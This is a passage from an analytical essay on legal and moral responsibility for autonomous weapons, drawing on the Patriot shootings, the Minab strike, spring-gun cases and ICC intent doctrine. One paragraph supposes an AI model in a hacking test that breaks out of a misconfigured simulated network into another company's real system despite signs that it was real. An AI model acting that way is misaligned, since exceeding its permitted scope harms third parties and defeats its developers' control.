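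Military figures show a larger drop. In 2026, Air Force Times reported Pentagon data on its Maven system, which helps analysts find objects in images and other data. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The data first appeared in a 2024 Bloomberg report, so today's version may well be better. The figures also don't directly measure how often a lorry is mistaken for a tank, because overall accuracy counts that and a missed tank as the same sort of error. And Maven advises people, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But a system whose accuracy halves in bad weather has no single error rate, and a manual that gives only one figure misleads commanders about how the system performs in those conditions.

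The same article quotes a Ukrainian interviewee who said automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. Missing a camouflaged radar harms no civilian, but the army puts civilians at risk if it responds by lowering the match threshold.

The ICRC argues that war makes autonomous weapons inherently less reliable than peacetime use would suggest. An enemy can hack them, feed false signals to their sensors or use decoys, and they can interact with other weapons in unplanned ways. An enemy who learns that the munition looks for a folded mast may start to park radars among crane lorries. Testers can foresee that the enemy will do something like this, and can try some tricks themselves, but they cannot reliably estimate the effect because they measure the error rate before the enemy adapts.

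Software that keeps learning in the field makes a weapon's behaviour harder to foresee. Scherer compared such a weapon with a howitzer. A soldier trained on one howitzer can operate any other of the same model, but a soldier using a learning weapon would also need to know what that individual weapon had learned in earlier battles. He imagined one that had fought in the Caucasus, where houses with certain features often hid snipers. In a later war it fires a rocket at a similar house and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor place for a sniper. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, because each officer had given similar orders before without trouble.

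Developers can also misjudge the test itself. Suppose a company measures how well an AI model can hack by setting it loose in a simulated network and telling it that nothing there is real. A misconfiguration has left the network connected to the internet, and the model breaks into another company's system, although there are signs that this system is not part of the simulation. The developers foresaw that the model would try to hack, since the test was meant to measure that ability, but not that the test network would be open to the internet or that the model would carry on despite the signs.

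### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot tracks and classifies incoming objects by radar. On 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's crew relied on software to identify their target, but they launched the missile themselves, so this was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

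The British board of inquiry listed the classification settings among eight contributory factors (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The software treated an object as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, if its flight matched certain criteria and it did not answer an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it came in to land. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

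The crew's training was also a factor. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had focused more on generic threats than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew followed the rules of engagement, which the board found too weak to protect friendly aircraft. The American investigation found no negligence and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

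People far from the launch had also contributed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the two identification signals. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew could not see. When the inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", it meant that the battery was cut off from headquarters.

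The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died on 2 April. Two batteries had misidentified it as an Iraqi missile. This time the investigation found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. A false classification contributed to both shootings, but the crews' conduct differed, so an inquiry needed to examine the software and its settings as well as the crews.

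The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explained why such accidents were foreseeable across the whole force. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and about 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, so there were millions of chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone. The panel also found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks, but this war had more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. It recommended giving operators more control.

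The kind of harm was foreseeable as well. The encrypted identification signal performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The panel called this "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had ever fixed the problem. Since the classification software counted a missing reply as evidence that an object was hostile, a known weakness in the reply system was also a known danger to friendly pilots. This comes close to the known-defect case, except that the knowledge was spread across an institution and nobody has identified an engineer who read the warning and kept quiet.

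The same accidents can look rare or common depending on how one counts them. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which fits two allied aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles. Measured against all the sorties, the rate was about one in 20,000. In the valley, if three real radars pass during a mission along with the 300 civilian vehicles, and the munitions hit all three, then on average one strike in eleven will kill a civilian driver. A manual could accurately describe this weapon as wrong about one civilian vehicle in 1,000 or in 9% of its strikes. The second figure depends on how many radars are present, but it gives the commander a far better idea of what a strike is likely to hit.

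### The school strike in Iran

On 28 February 2026 a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported that the monitoring group Airwars puts the death toll between 157 and 168 and identified 123 of the dead as children. Many accounts blame outdated target data, though there is little official information about the cause. The strike often comes up in arguments about AI in war.

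An unnamed official told NPR that the United States opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found it at fault (*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). The findings were still unpublished in mid-October. Advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff that they would not be published until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg story. President Trump had said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible.

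The best-known explanation comes from press reports, which twenty-five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) summarised in a letter of 13 July with the caution "if accurate". According to these reports, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. The senators also mention an allegation that people planning the strikes ignored warnings about old intelligence. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Just Security also noted that officials thought an AI-assisted targeting system was an unlikely cause.

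If the reports are right, we can learn little about autonomous weapons from this mistake, because it involved a cruise missile sent to a fixed building that people had put on a list. The staff knew exactly which building the missile would hit, so they could have foreseen the particular strike by finding out what was in it. Nobody can do this for a lorry that has not yet driven into the valley. The mistake more closely resembles the known-defect case, since in both somebody had written down the vital fact and it did not reach the people who needed it. A legal duty to pass on such findings would have to cover target databases as well as weapons.

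### Should states ban weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict?

The ICRC's case for banning unpredictable autonomous weapons starts from the customary law rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These are weapons that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. The rule concerns a weapon's normal or expected uses, not a particular attack that is indiscriminate because of where it happens. The ICRC reasons that users cannot direct a weapon if they cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and that using such a weapon would be "tantamount to blind firing". Its concern is opaque software, especially software that can change its behaviour through learning after an attack has begun.

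In a complex swarm, the group's behaviour emerges from how the machines interact. The ICRC argues that users could predict this behaviour only as probability distributions for the environments they expect. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects, and concludes that such weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

Taken at face value, the ICRC's argument goes too far, because every weapon has an error rate. Gunners describe the accuracy of artillery by its circular error probable, the radius within which half the shells land. They know the distribution but not where the next shell will fall, yet artillery is lawful if they use it with care. If human analysts misidentify 16% of objects, as the Maven figures imply, then banning software that reliably misidentified 5%, because its errors are statistical, might lead to more civilian deaths. This is the strongest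 reply to the ICRC, and it defeats any objection based on probability alone.

The comparison with artillery does less to answer the worry about where the probabilities come from. A shell's scatter is centred on a point the gunner chose, and it depends on physical factors such as wind and barrel wear, which behave much the same from one country to the next. An autonomous munition's errors depend on what happens to drive past, and a building site can multiply them without any change to the weapon. The gunner can see on a map who lives where the shell might land, but the commander has no map of the objects the software will confuse with a radar. A statistical prediction is good enough for a lawful weapon only if the statistics hold where the army will use it, and with recognition software that is the hardest thing to establish.

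The ICRC words its proposed ban in two ways. The summary of its paper refers to weapons whose functioning and effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained", while the recommendation in the main text has "understood, predicted and explained". Read strictly, the first would ban a weapon only if it failed all three tests, and the second would ban it for failing any one. Engineers can often predict quite well how often a learned recogniser will be wrong without being able to explain why it gave one lorry a high score. The second wording might therefore prohibit the munition in the valley even if it rarely made errors, while the first would allow it.

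Both depend heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. Negotiators could define it by requiring a tested error rate for each type of terrain and weather, with a minimum number of trials, and by forbidding use outside those conditions, much as the mine protocol set numerical limits on failure. Such a rule would bar an army from using the munition in fog if the company had tested it only in sunshine. It would not have saved the driver in the case of unforeseen behaviour, where careful testing had found nothing wrong.

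## Can an earlier fault make someone answerable for a later harm?

In the known-defect case, the chief engineer could foresee the kind of harm that killed the lorry driver, but she did nothing wrong on the day he died and may have been working for another company by then. Anyone who blames her for his death has to rely on her conduct two years earlier. Criminal lawyers and moral philosophers have both tried to work out when that is fair, mostly by considering drunks, careless smokers and people who booby-trap their sheds.

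### Must the guilty mind and the criminal act coincide?

For most crimes, a prosecutor must prove that a criminal act and a guilty mind coincided in time. Suppose a man plans to poison his brother on Friday but accidentally runs him over and kills him on Thursday. He is not a murderer, because he was not trying to kill anyone while he was driving.

The guilty mind has to coincide with the act, but the death can follow much later, so this rule doesn't protect someone just because she set up a weapon long before it killed. Someone who posts a poisoned cake commits the act when she posts it, even if the victim leaves the cake in a cupboard for a week and she regrets it by then. Likewise, an engineer who set a low match threshold in order to kill lorry drivers would have had the guilty mind when she set it. War crimes law may require more than knowledge of a risk, but the delay alone would not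 excuse her.

The rule causes trouble when knowledge comes after the act. That is probably the chief engineer's position. Her team trained the software in good faith, before the tests exposed its confusion over crane lorries, and she did nothing once she knew.

English courts have dealt with this problem in two ways. The first comes from a 1968 case about a driver who stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused for a while to move it. The judges treated stopping and staying there as one continuing act, so it was enough that he formed the intention partway through. This reasoning is hard to apply to an engineer whose work on the software ended long ago.

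The House of Lords' *Regina v Miller* (1983) offers a more general solution. James Miller, who was squatting in an empty house, fell asleep while smoking and woke to find his mattress on fire. He moved to the next room and went back to sleep, and the fire did £800 of damage. The Lords upheld his conviction for arson. Lord Diplock saw no rational ground for excusing someone who fails "to counteract a danger that one has oneself created". The person must have been able to do something about the danger and, while failing to do it, must have had the state of mind that the crime requires, which for arson could be recklessness.

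This reasoning fits the chief engineer quite well. Her team created the danger, she learned of it, and for two years she could have written to the army about it. She could reply that the company created the danger collectively and that reporting it was somebody else's job. It seems weaker to reply that Miller's mattress was already burning, whereas the munition was harmless until someone launched it near a road, since the army had ordered the munition in order to launch it. Miller's case has no bearing on the commander's responsibility for what happened after launch, because without a working link the commander could not stop the munition.

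Some people lose control of themselves through their own choice. Continental lawyers deal with them under the doctrine of *actio libera in causa* ("an action free in its cause"). A man who gets drunk to find the courage to attack his neighbour cannot plead that he was too drunk to control himself. On one account, the doctrine is an exception to the coincidence rule, and courts combine his free choice to drink with his later, uncontrolled attack. On a rival account, no exception is needed because the drinking is the criminal act and the attack is its result, like the death in the posted cake example.

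Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1996 in the case of a drunk driver who killed two people. It held that the special doctrine was unnecessary for negligent killing, since he had already been careless by drinking when he could foresee that he would drive. This approach suits autonomous weapons better. A commander who activates a munition that nobody can recall gives up control for six hours, but is sober and free at launch, so a court can judge the launch itself. The doctrine is less useful against the officials who required the munition to work without a radio link, because they took away a later commander's control rather than their own.

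### The spring-gun cases

A spring gun is a firearm rigged to shoot whoever disturbs a wire. It is the closest ordinary precedent for a weapon that someone sets and leaves. English landowners once used spring guns against poachers, and in 1820 the Court of King's Bench decided that a trespasser who knew about the guns in a wood could not sue when one of them shot him. The outcry led Parliament to make setting them a crime seven years later, except inside a dwelling house at night.

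In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the injured man did not know about the spring gun. Thieves had taken flowers and roots worth more than £20 from Holbrook's walled garden, so he set the gun there with wires across the paths and gave no warning. Bird went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun injured him.

In *Bird v Holbrook*, the court allowed Bird to recover damages. According to *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926), Chief Justice Best thought the lack of notice showed that Holbrook wanted to injure trespassers, not merely deter them. Another judge, Burrough, relied on the broader principle that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". He reasoned that Holbrook could not even have taken Bird into custody if Holbrook had been there.

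The best-known American case is *Katko v Briney* (Iowa Supreme Court, 1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. Meyerowitz (2019) recounts in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* that on 11 June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed there and wired it to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it to hit an intruder in the stomach, then lowered it towards the legs at Bertha's suggestion. On 16 July Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and he lost much of his lower leg.

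Edward testified that he had not intended to injure anyone, and the Brineys' main defence was that the law permitted spring guns against burglars. The jury awarded Katko $30,000, a third of it in punitive damages. The Supreme Court upheld the award because the law values human safety above property and forbids people to protect an empty building with deadly force. The Brineys were liable even though they had set the gun five weeks earlier and were elsewhere when it fired.

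Both cases concerned compensation, but the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974) extended the reasoning to crime. Don Ceballos, who lived above his garage, found pry marks on the garage door after some of his tools were stolen. He mounted a loaded pistol inside and wired it to the door. Two days later, while he was out, an unarmed sixteen-year-old forced the lock with a crowbar and was shot in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the court unanimously upheld the conviction.

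Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar if he had been at home, so he could let the pistol do it. The court answered that this burglary threatened nobody's life, since the only people there were the two boys. More generally, it said that a person on the spot may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firemen and police officers as well as thieves.

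Some courts had excused the owner of a trap gun if it hit a person whom he could lawfully have shot himself. The Californian judges refused to apply this exception in criminal cases, partly because guilt would then depend on "fortuitous results". If two owners set identical guns, one could be a criminal and the other not, only because different people had opened their doors. The ICRC avoids this problem by treating activation as the unlawful act.

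Even so, Ceballos committed an assault only because somebody opened the door. A legislature can remove that element of luck by punishing the setting of the gun. Section 31 of the *Offences Against The Person Act, 1861*, as the Irish Statute Book reproduces it, made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to cause serious injury, or to knowingly leave one in place. Iowa, where Katko won his case against the Brineys, now has a similar rule. Under Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), it is a crime to set a gun that can seriously injure someone. An Iowa court had reasoned similarly in 1873 in *37 Iowa 613*, a case about a gun set to protect grapes, where it held that the unlawful act was "preparing the means" by which the gun's owner endangered the plaintiff's life. This is the most useful idea in the spring-gun cases for assigning responsibility at design time, because it makes the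 preparation itself a wrong.

### Who answers for the device's mistakes?

The spring-gun victims most like the lorry driver are people the gun's owner never meant to shoot. In a 1923 Virginia case, a shopkeeper fixed a spring gun to his shop door, and it killed a policeman checking that the door was locked. The court upheld the shopkeeper's conviction for second-degree murder.

If the shopkeeper had been inside and had honestly and reasonably mistaken the policeman for a dangerous burglar, he might have had a defence. Bohlen and Burns asked why he should lose it by leaving a gun in his place, and found the answer in *State v Green* (1921), a South Carolina case. To rely on such a mistake, the owner must show that the circumstances looked threatening and that he believed they were. The second requirement protects innocent people, since a person at the scene may notice something that shows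 the visitor is harmless. A gun triggered by a wire cannot form that belief, so the owner who sets it bears the risk that it will hit the wrong person.

The law may excuse a soldier who looks at a crane lorry, honestly mistakes it for a radar vehicle and fires. In the valley, nobody looked at the lorry. The commander believed that the munition would mostly find radars, but that is a belief about the weapon, and no person held a mistaken belief about the driver. If courts followed *State v Green*, the people who set the munition could not rely on the excuse that the soldier would have had.

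That conclusion does not carry over so easily to war. An owner may hardly ever kill to protect a garden or an empty farmhouse, so a spring gun there threatens almost only people he has no right to shoot. But under IHL a commander may destroy an enemy radar and its crew from a hundred miles away, without warning and without being in danger. Most of what the munition does is therefore lawful, and setting it is not a wrong in itself. Judge Burrough's principle even favours the commander, because anyone who may attack the radar directly may also attack it indirectly. Getzler (2006), in *Use of Force in Protecting Property*, concluded that domestic law offers only limited guidance on excessive force by states, though he thought it more relevant where private actors do the fighting.

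Even within domestic law, Bohlen and Burns were reluctant to make the owner bear every risk. They suggested that someone who sets a gun at night to protect people sleeping in a house might deserve the leniency shown to a man who shoots at a would-be murderer and hits a passer-by. His purpose is lawful, he intends the gun only for burglars, and an innocent visitor is very unlikely at that hour. They admitted that no court had said so, but theirs is the better model for war because it makes the owner's liability depend on how likely an innocent person was to come along. By that test, a munition over empty desert resembles the gun in the occupied house, while one over a road that carries 300 civilian vehicles in six hours is closer to the gun on the shop door that a policeman tries every night.

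The Californian court's contrast between people and devices is also weaker for recognition software, which rejects most civilian vehicles, than for a wire that reacts to a thief and a fireman alike. And a person on the spot may judge badly. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide and killed two allied airmen. If tests showed that the munition confused fewer lorries with radars than soldiers do, the argument from human discretion would be much weaker. It would still have some force, because software can make mistakes that hardly any soldier would make, possibly including mistaking a lorry with a crane on its back for a radar.

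### Tracing blame back to an earlier choice

A very drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may control and understand little at the time, but most people still blame him. This puzzles philosophers because people usually deserve blame only for what they control and understand. The usual explanation, which philosophers call tracing, is that he is to blame for the crash because it resulted from his earlier free choice to drink.

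Holly Smith applied the same structure to ignorance in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He means well and does not know the danger, but he would have known if he had read his medical journal. Smith called the failure to read it a "benighting act", an act by which a person leaves himself ignorant, and asked whether blame for that act extends to the harmful treatment. A commander who skips the briefing on the munition's weaknesses is in the doctor's position. In the known-defect case, a commander who attended every briefing and asked about civilian vehicles has committed no benighting act, because the company withheld its test report.

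Tracing links two acts of one person. The chief engineer acted only once, at design time, and what came later was a strike by a machine. Blaming her is therefore more like blaming someone for the consequences of what she did than like blaming the driver for how he drove. The argument against her has four premises:

1. She acted freely at design time.
2. What she did, or failed to do, was wrong.
3. It led to the driver's death.
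4. She could reasonably have foreseen his death then, under some description.

If all four are true, she is to blame for the death.

It is hard to dispute that an engineer who fails to report a defect acts freely, although an employer who threatens to dismiss anyone who reports one takes on some of the blame. But she must also have done something wrong to be blameworthy for later deaths. An engineer who chooses a sensible threshold after honest testing also acts freely and contributes to later deaths, yet she is not blameworthy for that alone.

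The causal premise is easier to dispute, because the army might have ignored the engineer's warning, or the commander might have launched anyway. An investigator can often settle this by looking at how the army treated earlier warnings. The commander's free decision does not break the causal link, since the purpose of the engineer's work was for somebody to launch the munition.

One can also accept all four premises and still doubt the conclusion. A second engineer at another company might hide an identical defect, but no crane lorry ever drives past her munition. Some philosophers think the two women are equally to blame, because they made the same choice and the rest was luck. On that view the death shows how serious the fault was without adding to it, and the laws against setting spring guns are right to punish the setting itself. Courts and most ordinary people, however, do treat the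 death as making a difference.

### How specific must the foreseen harm be?

The premise about foresight is the most disputed. In "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005), Manuel Vargas described a teenager, Jeff, who deliberately makes himself a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. The plan works, and the behavior becomes second nature. Years later, as a manager, Jeff has to dismiss some employees and does it cruelly, without a thought. Most people would blame him, but his cruelty comes from a character he chose at fifteen, when he could not have foreseen the dismissals. Vargas concluded that such cases are common, and that philosophers must either blame people less often or rethink what responsibility requires.

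John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in "The Truth about Tracing" (2009) that Vargas had described the outcome too narrowly. They thought it was enough to make Jeff responsible that, when young, he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would at some point lead him to treat some people badly, even if he could not have foreseen dismissing particular people on a particular day. The House of Lords had taken a similar view in the case of the boy burned by the paraffin lamp.

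The reply is convincing in Jeff's case, but any outcome is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. Anyone who helps build a weapon can foresee that it may one day kill the wrong person. If that were enough, tracing would make everyone from the chief engineer to the battery supplier answerable for such a death.

A workable limit is that the description of the harm must be specific enough to give that person, at that time, a good reason to act differently. "I will treat people badly" was a good reason for Jeff not to become a jerk, but "a weapon may kill the wrong person" gives the battery supplier no reason to change the batteries. The detail needed therefore depends on what the person can change. An engineer can alter the recordings and the threshold, so she needs to know roughly which vehicles the software confuses. Headquarters staff can move the search area away from a road without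 knowing this, so a vaguer warning may be enough for them.

In the known-defect case, the chief engineer knew that the munition would mistake lorries with folded cranes for radars. Her knowledge was specific enough that she could have acted on it in any of three ways, so it is easy to trace blame for the death back to her. The commander is also to blame only if the commander failed to ask an obvious question.

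The company, the reviewers, headquarters and the commander all knew the error rate, so they all foresaw that the weapon would sometimes strike a civilian vehicle. The foresight premise therefore holds for all of them and does not separate the guilty from the innocent. Whether they were wrong to accept the rate depends on where they allowed the weapon to fly. One error in 1,000 may be acceptable over an empty plateau and indefensible over a busy road. If it is indefensible over the road, the fault lies mainly with whoever put the road inside the search area and with a commander who could have taken it out.

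If the behaviour was unforeseen, the engineers knew only that recognition software sometimes fails in untried conditions. After careful tests, that gave them no reason to prefer one threshold to another, so tracing does not make them answerable for the harm. Headquarters could not have foreseen more than the engineers did, but its officers could have drawn the search area to avoid the road. If that would have hampered the operation only slightly, even this general risk was a reason to do it.

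## Is it a war crime to set parameters while knowing the risk?

The chief engineer who kept quiet about the crane lorries probably deserves blame for the driver's death, but a prosecutor needs more than that to convict her or anyone else of a war crime. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains the best-known modern list of war crimes. Two of them might fit the strike in the valley. Article 8(2)(b)(i) covers intentionally directing attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) covers intentionally launching an attack while knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage anticipated. Both provisions apply to wars between states. For civil wars, the Statute repeats the crime of attacking civilians but not the crime of launching a disproportionate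 attack.

An engineer or a commander might commit a war crime directly if she performed the forbidden act in the required state of mind. Under separate rules, a person can also be guilty of helping with someone else's crime.

### Who directs or launches an attack?

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer, has argued that any movement of a machine can count as a criminal act, so the machine could be an offender. Gaeta (2024) rejects this in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, arguing that whoever uses an autonomous weapon in an attack performs the act, even though software finds and selects the target. A malfunction doesn't change who performed the act. If a fault sends an ordinary missile into a house, nobody doubts that the person who fired it carried out an attack, and the argument is about what that person knew.

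Gaeta also denies that "directing" an attack against civilians means aiming at them. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which breaks each offence into parts, lists directing the attack separately from the civilian status of its object. She points out that this separation would make little sense if "directed" already meant "aimed at". On her reading, the commander in the valley directed an attack whose object turned out to be a civilian, so only the commander's state of mind remains in dispute.

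The liability of people further from the launch is harder to determine. Gaeta observes that "directing" seems to cover every step in deciding on an attack, while "launching" seems limited to the actual use of violence. If so, the headquarters officers who set the search area could be guilty of directing an attack against civilians but not of launching a disproportionate one. It would be odd for liability to depend so much on the choice of verb, though a defence lawyer would certainly raise the argument.

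The main obstacle to holding engineers responsible is that a war crime must be linked to an armed conflict. Programmers usually work in peacetime, with no particular war in view, and Gaeta concludes that in principle they cannot be responsible for war crimes when the weapon fails. Marta Bo, lead author of the 2022 SIPRI study on accountability, disagrees. By Gaeta's account, Bo argues that programmers partly decide how a weapon will comply with IHL and keep that control while other people use the weapon, so they could be responsible if they could understand and foresee the risk of a crime.

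Bo is right about the control, but control does not establish the link to a war that a war crime requires. An engineer who set the threshold two years earlier for weapons going into general stock probably lacks that link. The company technician who lowers the threshold the evening before an operation has the link, and so does an engineer who retrains the software every few weeks for an army already fighting.

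The chief engineer in the known-defect case has a further defence, because her fault was mostly silence. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (a 2022 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris) explains that a person can seemingly commit a crime by omission only if the crime requires a result, such as a death. The Rome Statute's attack crimes punish conduct and require no result. The parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury, so a national court applying them might more easily convict someone who stayed silent.

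Gaeta mentions one way to hold people criminally responsible for what they do at design time without proving an attack. If courts held that the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also binds the individuals who study, develop or acquire a weapon, a serious failure to find out whether it was lawful could itself become a crime. She does not develop the idea, and no court seems to have adopted it.

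### What must the offender know?

Article 30 of the Statute (reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*) sets the default mental element for every crime. The offender must act with "intent and knowledge". She intends her conduct if she means to engage in it, and a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". She knows of a circumstance if she is aware that it exists.

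Each attack crime adds its own requirement. For civil wars, *Article 8 (2) (e)* of the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes requires that the offender intended to attack civilians. For a disproportionate attack between states, the elements reproduced by Case Matrix Network, an online legal commentary, require that the offender knew the attack would cause excessive harm. A footnote in the Elements adds that the offender must have personally made the judgement about whether the harm was excessive. A commander who never weighed the harm to drivers against the value of destroying radars is therefore harder to convict than one who did and attacked anyway.

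In July 2026, a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station and had no link to it in flight. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks who intended those deaths, since the operators chose a type of target, not a victim. He thinks a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution.

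He is probably right about the three deaths, but the operators did choose the propane tanks. If the petrol station was not a military objective, they intentionally attacked a civilian object, which is also a crime under the Rome Statute, and a prosecutor would not have to prove anything about the software. The problem is harder when people choose a lawful category, as the army in the valley did. The commander wanted to destroy radars, not kill the driver. A conviction would depend on whether being aware of a risk counts as being aware that something "will occur".

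### How the ICC settled on virtual certainty

The court's judges first interpreted intent broadly. In January 2007, a chamber sent Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, to trial on charges of recruiting children under fifteen as soldiers. It held that intent included *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees that a harm may result and accepts it. Judges could infer acceptance from the decision to go ahead if the risk was substantial, but a low risk required clear or express acceptance. The chamber excluded a taxi driver who speeds along a local road, trusting that his skill will prevent a fatal accident, because he has not accepted that outcome.

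Under this test, the people in the known-error-rate case could be liable. The company, the legal reviewers and headquarters all accepted a documented rate of wrongful strikes, and signing that document looks very much like express acceptance. A careless officer who never read it would resemble the taxi driver and might escape liability.

A different chamber rejected the broad view in June 2009, when it confirmed charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had fought in the Central African Republic. The judges stressed that the drafters of Article 30 wrote "will occur", not "may occur". They excluded *dolus eventualis* and recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and required "virtual certainty" that the consequence would follow unless something unexpected prevented it. Trial judges took the same position in 2014 in the case of Germain Katanga,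 another Congolese militia leader, and the Appeals Chamber adopted it in Lubanga's case that December. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) criticises this threshold as narrow and poorly suited to autonomous military operations.

The court has never said what probability counts as virtual certainty. By the earlier figures, a six-hour mission over the valley has a 26% chance of killing at least one driver by mistake. Under any plausible reading of the 2014 judgment, that chance does not amount to knowledge that a driver will die.

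### The looser test from the Yugoslavia tribunal

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that besieged Sarajevo, where his troops shot and shelled civilians for about two years. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried him under a provision, derived from Additional Protocol I, that makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully". In December 2003 the trial judges held that a person who attacks civilians recklessly does so wilfully, though negligence is not enough. The prosecution had to show both that the attacker was aware, or should have been aware, that the victims were civilians, and that no reasonable person in the circumstances could have taken them for combatants.

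Gaeta reads the Galić judgment as requiring intent to attack, but only recklessness about whom the attack hits. A Bosnian court followed this approach in 2009 when it convicted Novak Dukić, an officer whose artillery had shelled the town of Tuzla. Under the Galić test, a commander who read the error rate in the manual and then sent the munition over a busy road for six hours could be convicted of a war crime.

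Galić's soldiers could see many of the people they shot, and the attacks went on so long that judges could infer a policy from the pattern, whereas the commander in the valley saw nobody and launched once. To apply Galić to this launch, a court would have to treat knowing an error rate as equivalent to knowing about the people in a sniper's sight, which the judgment does not do.

The ICC may still be able to prosecute some attacks of this kind. Gaeta thinks the court can prosecute indiscriminate attacks as war crimes only if they were disproportionate or the offender intended to hit civilians. However, in the 2019 case of Bosco Ntaganda, a former deputy of Lubanga's, the court's trial judges held that the crime of attacking civilians may include attacks on an area as a whole if the attacker knew that civilians were there. The munition examines vehicles one by one, so using it differs from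 shelling a village. But activating it over traffic starts to resemble firing into an area if its error rate is high enough or nobody has tested it.

Galić also matters in national courts, where states that have joined Additional Protocol I must prosecute grave breaches of it, however the ICC treats recklessness. These courts are more likely than the ICC to hear a case about the death of one lorry driver, because the ICC takes only sufficiently grave cases.

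### Mistakes and deliberate ignorance

A defendant will usually plead a mistake. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it "negates the mental element required by the crime". The mistake does not have to be reasonable. Some negotiators doubted that the Statute needed this provision, since a person without the required mental element is not guilty anyway.

The commander is in a much better position than the owner of a spring gun, who under *State v Green* could not plead a mistake that nobody at the scene had made. At the ICC, the prosecutor has to prove that the commander intended a civilian to be the object of the attack. A commander with no belief about the lorry is as well protected as one with a false belief.

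Whether the army broke IHL is a separate question on which lawyers disagree. Gaeta thinks a strike on civilians still violates many of the rules even if it results from an honest and reasonable mistake. She notes that others, including Abhimanyu George Jain, a lawyer who has written on autonomous cyber weapons, argue that the targeting rules implicitly permit such mistakes.

Article 30 gives commanders a reason to avoid learning about a weapon's weaknesses, because it requires awareness and has no equivalent of the words "should have been aware" in Galić. Judges may infer knowledge from the circumstances, so a commander who locked the manual away unread would probably not convince them by claiming ignorance. But an officer who simply doesn't ask, in an army that never passes on test results, is not liable under Article 30.

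### Should recklessness be enough?

Bo argued in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) that the crime of attacking civilians would work better if its mental element (*mens rea*) included recklessness and *dolus eventualis*. A person who uses AI in an attack and knowingly accepts that it may kill civilians acts criminally, but a strict reading of intent does not cover this conduct. Gaeta agrees with Bo that either intent includes at least the most serious kinds of risk-taking, or most indiscriminate attacks are not crimes under the Statute.

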